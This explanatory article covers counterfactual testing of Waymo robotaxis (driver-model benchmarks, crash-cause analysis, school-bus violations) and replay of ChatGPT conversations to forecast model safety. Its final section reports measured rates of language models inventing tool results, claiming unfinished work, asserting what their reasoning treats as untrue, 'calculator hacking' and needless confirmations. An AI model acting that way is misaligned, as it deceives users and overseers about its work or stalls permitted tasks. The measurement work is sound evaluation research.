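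In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, such as turning across another car's path. It avoided all of these crashes, which mostly shows that it didn't repeat the mistake that started them. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the crash in 32 of these (82%) and made it less severe in 4 (10%). In the remaining 3 (8%), another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the outcome stayed much the same.

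Scanlon and colleagues warn that a single simulation based only on a police report may not be reliable. The selection of cases also favours the software. Every simulation started from a crash that had killed someone, so the study could count deaths avoided but couldn't detect new crashes that the software might cause in ordinary driving. Some of the original drivers may also have been drunk, tired or distracted, which would make them easy to outperform.

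### An always attentive driver

To set a higher standard, Waymo introduced a model in 2022 of a driver who is never drunk or sleepy and always looks at the road ahead. The model is called NIEON, which stands for non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that no human drives like this all the time.

The hard part of building such a model is deciding how quickly the driver reacts. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but on a road there is often no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* describes the solution: start the clock when something happens that contradicts the driver's expectations, and let evidence of the conflict build up until the driver responds. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) credits this idea to earlier work by Johan Engström and colleagues. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving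 System* (2022) gives the resulting model as a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising evidence takes to build. Suppose the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.7 (both figures are invented). If a car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is plain within 0.3 seconds, the driver responds after 0.71 seconds. If an oncoming car drifts across the line over 2 seconds, the driver responds after 1.9 seconds. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

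Waymo then compared NIEON with its own software on 16 of the Chandler simulations. In all 16, the software was in the responding role and the conflict needed an urgent response. In an engineering society paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report that NIEON made 5 of the collisions less severe and failed to improve 1. It therefore avoided the other 10, which matches the 62.5% Waymo had announced. The 75% figure for Waymo's software corresponds to 12 collisions avoided.

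| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software avoided only two more crashes than NIEON, too few to support a general claim about how often it would beat an attentive human. The difference in injury risk is larger, with 7% of the risk remaining under the software and 16% under NIEON.

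The two studies together suggest that the comparison leaves out crashes the software avoided without any emergency. Of the 39 simulations in the responding role, 3 were the rear-end crashes. If the 16 conflicts come from the other 36, the software must have avoided 20 crashes without an emergency. Adding the 12 it avoided during conflicts gives the total of 32. Waymo says that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable crashes this way, for instance by slowing down early to let a car ahead turn left. So the software seems to have prevented more deaths by avoiding emergencies than by reacting to them. Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and they used NIEON to study only the second.

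### The driver who slows down first

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, centres his criticism on this omission. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a careful human would have driven more cautiously past a school at drop-off time, before any child ran out. A model like NIEON measures the response to a child who has already appeared, so it can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he adds that a careful driver might have taken another route.

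Others compare the robotaxi with the people who actually drive past schools. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that many humans break the speed limit in school zones and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because they have different human drivers in mind. United Nations rules for automated driving use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, which is closer to the driver Koopman has in mind.

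It isn't clear how cautious the robotaxi was. It was going 8 mph below the limit, but it had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. Koopman sees no reason to assume that it had adapted to the surroundings, since Waymo would probably have said so if it had.

### Moving the branch point

Waymo and Koopman disagree largely about where to put the branch point, the moment when the simulated human takes over. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the human takes over at 17 mph, as the girl comes into view. Koopman would have the human take over earlier, when the driver can still choose the speed.

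A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction. Assume that every driver brakes at 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²), that the brakes take full effect at once, and that the girl comes into view when the car is a fixed distance D from the point of impact. A driver who approaches at speed v and reacts after t seconds then hits her at

√(v² − 2 × 7.85 × (D − vt))

if the car reaches her before it stops.

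At 17 mph, or 7.60 m/s, a human who hits her at 14 mph has braked over the last

(7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 7.85) ≈ 1.18 m

and covered 7.60t metres before that, so D = 7.60t + 1.18. From 10 mph, or 4.47 m/s, the same human covers 4.47t metres while reacting and needs another 1.27 to stop. He stops in time if

4.47t + 1.27 < 7.60t + 1.18

which is true for any reaction time above 0.03 seconds. So a human who had slowed to 10 mph would not have hit her, whatever reaction time Waymo used in its model.

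The same calculation applies to the robotaxi. It needs 3.22 m to brake from 17 to 6 mph, about 2 m more than the human's braking distance. A car at 17 mph covers that extra distance in 0.27 seconds, so the robotaxi's advantage is that it brakes about a quarter of a second sooner. If the human takes 1 second to react, as in the table, D is about 8.8 m and the robotaxi's reaction time is 0.73 seconds.

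| Speed on approach | Attentive human | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 24 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 14 mph | Just stops in time | Stops 1.7 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops 3.0 m short | Stops 4.2 m short |

The row for 17 mph reproduces Waymo's claim. The row for 25 mph supports Riggs, because a human driving at the speed limit would have hit the girl without slowing. The lower rows support Koopman. A human who approached at 14 mph would have avoided the collision despite reacting more slowly than the robotaxi, and one who approached at a speed between 14 and 15 mph would have done about as well as the robotaxi. The robotaxi would also have avoided her if it had still been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

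The handover wouldn't have to be much earlier for the simulated driver to slow from 17 to 10 mph, which takes 1.6 seconds at a gentle 0.2 g. But the calculation can't show whether a careful driver would have slowed down, or by how much. To find that out, researchers would need to measure how people judged to be careful drivers approach a queue of cars outside a school.

The model's reaction time also has a large effect. A human who braked a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph instead of 14, and one who braked a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) says more generally that the estimated chance that a skilled, attentive human could prevent a crash depends strongly on the choice of driver model. A range of impact speeds for different human drivers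 would have been more informative than Waymo's single figure.

The illustration probably understates the benefit of slowing down. The girl crossed from the car's left, and its right headlight was the last part of the car in her way, so a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her even without stopping.

The point at which the simulated human takes over would also matter if engineers used these comparisons to train the car. A car rewarded for beating a human who takes over when the child appears would learn to brake sooner. To teach it to approach more slowly, engineers would have to compare it with a human who takes over earlier, for instance at the corner.

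### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver, a more complete model of a human driver than NIEON. NIEON focuses on when a driver reacts, while the Reference Driver also models how a driver chooses between braking and swerving and can revise that choice as the situation develops. Waymo says it can also model "proactive avoidance," the ability Koopman found missing, by showing how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of a conflict.

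The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works. In each time step, the computer goes through up to five stages:

1. Perception: the simulated driver registers how large another car looks and how fast that size is growing. A car of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at about Wv/d², so doubling the distance cuts the growth to a quarter. Below a fixed threshold, the driver notices no growth.
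2. Prediction: the computer generates many possible paths for the other car. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road, but relaxes this preference once the other car has started to break them.
3. Surprise: the computer scores how badly the driver's current plan now seems likely to turn out and adds the score to a running total. The driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
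4. New plan: the computer then tries out a limited number of plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity combines penalties for collisions, thin safety margins, leaving the lane, losing speed and harsh braking or steering. Plans that would yield useful information get a bonus.
5. Action: the driver carries out the first step of the plan. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

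In one simulation, the driver was following another car at 15 m/s (34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front braked hard. The driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to build up enough surprise for a new plan, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with humans in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and kept those settings for the third.

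The first was a car braking ahead. In 896 simulations, response times increased with the gap between the cars, much as they do in a pooled analysis of human studies.

In the second, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane at one of three angles. Most people in a British driving simulator avoided a crash at the steep and shallow angles but crashed at the medium one, where they couldn't tell which way the other car would go. The model followed the same pattern and crashed in 82.3% of the medium-angle cases. This fell to 51.6% when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. The model matched the timing of people's steering less closely, and at the shallow angle it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

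The third test is the most convincing because the model hadn't been fitted to it. A car turned right at a junction and pulled out in front of drivers who had the right of way. The simulated drivers' median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the medians for people in a Canadian simulator. The simulated drivers also crashed about as often as the people did, though slightly less often when the other car didn't stop before turning. In that version, roughly a tenth of the people crashed without visibly reacting, perhaps because of distraction, which the model doesn't simulate.

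These results show that the model reproduces how ordinary people react in an emergency, including their failures. Waymo, however, presents it as a careful and competent driver, which is a different standard. Without the assumption that other drivers follow the rules, the simulated driver avoided the crash at the junction in nearly every run. A similar assumption about pedestrians could make the model a lenient benchmark outside a school, where a careful driver would expect some children to run into the road.

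The three tests also provide little evidence about anticipation, because each begins shortly before another car does something unexpected. An earlier version of the model dealt with driving past objects that block the view. But Schumann and colleagues write that the current version needs further work to handle several road users hidden behind objects, and additional ways of perceiving someone who steps into the road from the side. The current version also assumes that other road users don't react to the simulated driver.

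The Santa Monica crash, in which a child ran out from behind an SUV, combines two of these difficulties. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention the crash, and there seems to be no published result from applying the Reference Driver to it. The 14 mph figure came months before the announcement, and Koopman treats it as the product of a model like NIEON. If Waymo does apply the Reference Driver, it will have to choose a branch point, the moment when the simulated driver takes over. If the child is already in view at that moment, a driver that can anticipate danger will look no more cautious than NIEON.

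### Which objects were needed for the crash

Changing the driver shows whether a different driver would have avoided a crash. Investigators can also keep the driver and change the surroundings to find out what led the car to crash. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, developed mainly at King's College London. The researchers remove obstacles from a simulated track, run the same car again, and look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash.

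An explanation must meet two conditions to make sense. It may include only obstacles that the car's sensors detected before the crash, since obstacles further down the track can't have influenced the crash. The car must also hit the same obstacle as it did originally. In one example, the car still crashed after the researchers removed the second obstacle, but it hit something else, so the remaining obstacles didn't explain the original crash.

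Finding the smallest set by trying every combination of n detected obstacles would take 2ⁿ simulations, or 1,024 for 10 obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues therefore start with a sample of random removals and note which ones prevent the original crash. If removing a set of k obstacles prevents it and no smaller part of that set was found to do so, each obstacle in the set gets a responsibility of 1/k. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash scores 1, and one that has to be removed together with another scores 1/2. The computer then starts from an empty track and puts the obstacles back, highest score first, until the crash happens again. Finally, it checks whether a smaller part of that set would be enough to cause the crash.

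The test used 32 simulated crashes of a car controlled by a neural network. The table shows the median number of simulations for each level of difficulty. The faster method used a sample of 200 random removals.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Trying every combination | Using responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
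| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The shortcut saves work only on the more crowded tracks, where it needed about a third as many simulations. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reports the team's claim that it can reduce the work by orders of magnitude. The closest result in the paper is from a version without the last step, which needed about a tenth as many simulations on the most crowded tracks but typically identified 7 to 10 obstacles instead of 3.

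The same article describes the method as working backwards through events to find those that caused the crash, which goes beyond what the researchers tested. They looked for objects, not for moments at which the car could have acted differently, and they leave a fuller treatment of time to later work. They also searched only for obstacles that are sufficient for the crash, and have yet to search for the fewest obstacles whose removal would prevent it.

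Applied to the Santa Monica collision, the method might show that the girl and the Suburban that hid her were enough to cause the crash, and that the other queuing cars made no difference. It couldn't identify the robotaxi's speed as a cause, because it changes only the surroundings and leaves the robotaxi's policy as it is. An investigator who wanted to test the speed would have to set it by hand.

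A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), considers how much a factor would have to change to prevent a failure, as well as whether the factor was present. A factor gets more responsibility if a small change to it would have prevented the failure. This method, which the researchers tested in two driving simulators, resembles the search for the smallest change that reverses a loan refusal. In the illustration above, approach speed would get a large share of the responsibility if an investigator included it as a factor, because the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had been going 1 mph slower.

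## Turning flagged robotaxi driving into training data

Engineers can use counterfactuals to change how a robotaxi drives, as well as to judge its driving after a collision. They take a poor manoeuvre from ordinary driving, work out what the car should have done, and train the software on the better manoeuvre.

Waymo described its version of this process in December 2025, the same month it recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses.

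### How the loop works

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, three AI systems do most of the work. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates virtual roads and traffic, and the Critic evaluates driving. Waymo combines them in what it calls its outer learning loop:

1. The Critic goes through recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for the flagged events and adds them to the Driver's training data.
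3. The Simulator tests the retrained Driver, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo puts the new version on the road once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

Suppose a car pulls out to pass a cyclist, meets oncoming traffic and has to swerve back. A better decision might have been to stay behind the cyclist for another three seconds. The new training example would pair the recorded scene with that decision.

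There is also an inner loop that uses no new recordings. The Driver trains in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties based on the Critic's evaluations.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven much further without anyone at the wheel. The Driver's behavior therefore determines which situations end up in its training data, which creates a feedback loop. If the Driver avoids a difficult left turn by taking another route, Waymo will have few recordings of that turn to train it on.

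### What the World Model adds

In February 2026, Waymo announced the World Model, a simulator component based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive 3D environments. The World Model produces both camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change the car's route, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users, and can request snow or darkness in plain language.

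Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images fail when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from there. Waymo's World Model generates the missing view. One of Waymo's examples starts with a real event and then switches to generated images, so the switch is a natural branch point.

Waymo says engineers can use its world model to ask whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The answer depends on what the other drivers would have done, which a model can get wrong even when its images look realistic. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, driving world models often left out a car that appeared only later in the recording. Waymo hasn't said whether its model uses the later part of a recording, and it gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

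Waymo also doesn't explain in its two announcements how it produces the better alternatives. A human expert could write them, or a slower planning program could compute them. If the Critic instead picks the best of many candidates, it will tend to pick ones it overrates, just as an algorithm that compares many sepsis treatments tends to pick those that did well by chance. Waymo gives no figures for how much bad driving the Critic misses or how many corrections still work on real roads.

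### When the Driver and the Critic make the same mistake

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it to each task, then trains smaller models to imitate the large ones, which are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo presents this shared origin as a strength because an improvement to the foundation model can benefit all three, but an error in it could also affect all three.

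Let p_D be the share of encounters in which the Driver makes a mistake, p_C the share that the Critic misjudges, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of error. The share in which both go wrong is

p_D × p_C + ρ √(p_D (1 − p_D) × p_C (1 − p_C))

Suppose the Driver makes a mistake in 1% of encounters with some hazard, and the Critic misjudges 5% of those encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the Driver makes 100 mistakes. If the two systems' errors are independent, the Critic misses 5 of these mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it misses about 70. The Critic is right 95% of the time in both cases, so you couldn't see the difference from its overall accuracy.

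Nobody outside Waymo knows how strong the correlation is. The Critic has one clear advantage because it works from recordings and can take into account what happened after the decision. The foundation model also produces an explicit list of objects and their properties, so engineers can write simple checks, such as whether the car moved while a bus's stop arm was out. But such a check fails if the shared network doesn't recognise the stop arm. A separate layer of software in the car checks each planned path, though Waymo doesn't say whether this layer checks for traffic violations as well as collisions.

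Waymo also uses the large version of the Critic to build evaluation data sets, so if the Critic rates a bad manoeuvre as good, the same error could enter both the training data and the test. Evidence from outside the system, such as a police citation or video from a school bus, doesn't depend on the Critic's ratings.

### Recorded traffic that does not react

A simulator can also give a false outcome because the other road users behave as they did in the recording, even though the robotaxi now does something else. *Waymax*, by Gulino, Fu and colleagues, describes a research simulator from Waymo with a log playback mode, in which all other road users move exactly as recorded. In one demonstration, recorded cars drive straight through a stopped vehicle.

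Suppose a robotaxi drove past a school bus at 10 m/s (22 mph) with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. Engineers want to know what would have happened if the robotaxi had stopped, braking at 3 m/s². In log playback the car behind doesn't slow down, so after t seconds the gap is

15 − 1.5t² metres

The gap closes after 3.16 seconds, just before the robotaxi stops, and the simulator records a rear-end collision at 9.5 m/s. A real driver behind it would almost certainly have braked. Training on this result would teach the Driver that stopping for school buses is dangerous.

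Log playback can also hide the benefit of an action. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the robotaxi was coming fast. If the robotaxi slows down in the simulation, the recorded pedestrian still waits, so slowing down seems to achieve nothing.

Waymax's other mode keeps recorded vehicles on their recorded paths but lets them adjust their speed. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another:

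acceleration = a [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The desired gap grows with the car's speed and with how quickly it is closing on the car ahead. If the actual gap shrinks to half the desired one, the last term is 4, and the car decelerates at 3a or more. In the school bus example, the car behind would slow down as the robotaxi did.

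These cars still can't swerve or change lanes. Waymo describes its Simulator as more advanced, with road users that respond to the Driver, but the Simulator still has to predict their responses. If it uses the same predictions as the Driver, a simulated bus will do what the Driver predicted, and the test will miss any error in that prediction.

### How the cars came to pass school buses

A wrong prediction about buses caused trouble on real roads. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has stopped with its signals on. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

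On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped at a side street to the right of a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off. A media report led to a federal investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that earlier incidents of this kind were therefore likely.

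Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle.

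The cars had therefore recognised the bus. Training on more pictures of school buses wouldn't have fixed their behaviour, but training on examples in which the car stays stopped might have. But the Critic would have had to mark driving on as wrong, and if it shared the Driver's mistaken prediction, it could have approved driving on as a courtesy to the bus driver.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident.

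The public record doesn't show that the learning loop produced this correction. The filing credits field monitoring and analysis by engineers, and doesn't mention the Critic or training on generated alternatives. Engineers may have retrained the Driver or changed a rule by hand. The later incidents therefore can't count as a test of the loop unless Waymo discloses how it made the correction.

### The recall and the violations that followed

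The Austin school district had also been recording violations and counted 19 in all. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a district letter described in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed and that the average was 1.5 a week (Quartz, *Waymo has a school bus problem*). Some of the five may have involved cars without the new software, since installation took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), but Waymo refused.

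Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in early December and filed it on 10 December. The recall was a formality because every car already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The company met with the school district in December to understand the problem better, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

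The correction probably covered only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. But Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to a district spokesman quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. At least eight of Austin's citations must have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not yet established. Atlanta's schools also counted violations from May 2025, before the faulty software was released in August (Education Week, 2026).

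Austin's total reached 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including at least four since the update. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy for 2,895 Waymo vehicles was adequate. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that the agency wants to know why. NHTSA kept the total confidential but listed eight citations from Austin. Reuters's report on the query gave Austin's total as 19, which appears to be the district's figure from a year earlier.

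Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating. The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for responding poorly to officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

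### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

NHTSA's finding shows that violations continued after the update, but not whether they became rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about 9 weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction, and the recall query came 50 weeks after that. If 20 incidents had happened in the first period and 30 in the second, most (60%) would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. If all 30 had happened before the end of March, the rate in the 19 weeks after the correction would have been 1.6, a much smaller improvement.

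Waymo's cars were also driving more, which would lead to more violations even with the same software. The company passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and had reached nearly 200 million by February 2026, an average of roughly three million miles a week. NHTSA's estimate in October was two million a week.

Encounters with stopped school buses would be a better denominator than miles, because a car that operates mostly at night rarely meets one. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has publicly given only a rough figure of thousands of encounters a week nationwide.

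The number of violations counted also depends on how hard people look for them. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district will catch violations that another city would miss. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it knew of one incident, from the media. It then required Waymo to hand over every complaint, citation and internal report on the subject. Later incidents may have been more likely to be counted.

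Austin's figures allow a rough comparison, since the cameras were in use before and after the update. There were about five school weeks between 17 November and 14 January, assuming three weeks of holidays. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about eight in that period, and the district recorded four or five. If the underlying rate had not changed, a count that low would still occur between 10% and 20% of the time. This is weak evidence that the update helped, and it doesn't account for changes in how much Waymo drove in Austin.

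Waymo's statement about citations has similar limits. The period since March includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo's own earliest known case, also on 22 September, came from field monitoring and didn't lead to a citation.

The comparison with human drivers is just as uncertain. Waymo's safety chief cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, or about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's cars had 24 in half a school year, so they did better than humans only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of encounters with stopped buses. If human violations have since fallen, as he also said, that threshold would be higher.

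### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one of the later violations had a cause that the November update didn't address. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hit.

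The Driver and the remote worker made this decision together. An investigator could test the worker's part by changing the worker's answer to "Yes" and leaving the software alone. The car would then presumably have stayed stopped. Retraining the Driver wouldn't have corrected the worker's mistake. It could have prevented the violation only by making the car recognise the signals without help, or stay stopped despite the worker's answer.

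A Critic that evaluated only the car's movements might flag this as a driving error, with staying stopped as the better alternative. If engineers added many such examples to the training data, the Driver could learn to disregard remote workers in general, much as consistency training taught language models to ignore correct hints along with wrong ones.

How much weight the answer deserves depends on how reliable the workers are. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 80%, and workers answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

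0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That probability is far too high to drive past a bus that may be loading children, when waiting would take a few seconds. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, the probability would fall to about 1%. Waymo could add this check without retraining anything, though two workers looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

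## Replaying real conversations with a new language model

Developers can test a new chatbot model on a past conversation by deleting the old model's last reply and letting the new model answer instead. This is easier than testing new driving software on an old trip, for which Waymo has to simulate the street, because most of what a chatbot responds to is text that its developers have on record. Replaying enough conversations before a release lets developers estimate how often the new model will mislead users or give them dangerous help.

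OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025 and called it "production evaluations", where "production" is the industry's word for real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, Y. The branch point comes just after the chosen message. They keep the conversation up to there, remove the rest, and generate one reply with the new model, X. Another language model then checks the reply for unwanted behaviour. If r(X → Y) is the share of replies that show some behaviour when X answers in Y's conversations, and r(X) is the share once X is in real use, the forecast is simply

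r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

After the release, the researchers run the same checks on X's real replies to see how far off they were.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software removed identifying information first, and the researchers published only overall rates. They took conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, corporate accounts and anything with an attached file. The forecasts may therefore not hold for users such as a law firm that uploads contracts.

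They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something.

### How close the forecasts came

The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

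| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

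The replay predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. For the last two behaviours it predicted a large fall, but the rates rose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the GPT-5 releases was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the replay got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused failures before, cover only some of the behaviours. Of 13 changes of at least that size that both methods could predict, the replay predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts 7.

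Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate on 8, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made only partly in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. When they later corrected errors in their data, the advantage over the difficult prompts shrank and became only borderline significant (p = 0.047). They say this result no longer counts as confirmation.

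To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 in its own conversations, much like a rerun baseline. Because the model and conversations were the same, the rate should have matched the one in real use, and any gap had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors came from such gaps. They suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the live service, which they say they have fixed. Without these gaps, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking.

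Very rare failures are a different problem, because a replay can easily miss them altogether. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

of turning up in a replay of a million. If a popular chatbot has a billion conversations, the same failure will happen about 100 times. Developers still need deliberate attacks and artificial scenarios to look for failures like these.

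### Users who would have answered differently

Williams and colleagues generate only one reply from the new model, so they don't have to invent the user's messages. But the new model still has to continue a conversation that the old model shaped. For example, if the old model answered a question about a tax form incorrectly, the user might have spent three messages correcting it, which wouldn't have been needed with a better model. A single reply also can't show a user gradually coming to depend on the model, or pressing it until it stops refusing. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

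The researchers measured part of this problem. The rates when GPT-5.4 answered in GPT-5.2's conversations differed from the rates in its own conversations by a factor of at most 2.5, so changes in how people used the model had a limited effect. But those two models are only a few months apart, and a model that can do a new kind of work will attract requests that don't appear in the old conversations.

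### Files and tools that have moved on

Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as talks. A website the original model looked up may have changed, and a file it edited may be gone. Developers can restore a computer's saved state to rerun a single step of a coding task, but real work also depends on outside services. Running an untested model on the live services could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

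Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. The original session helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently, which is also when a replay would be most informative.

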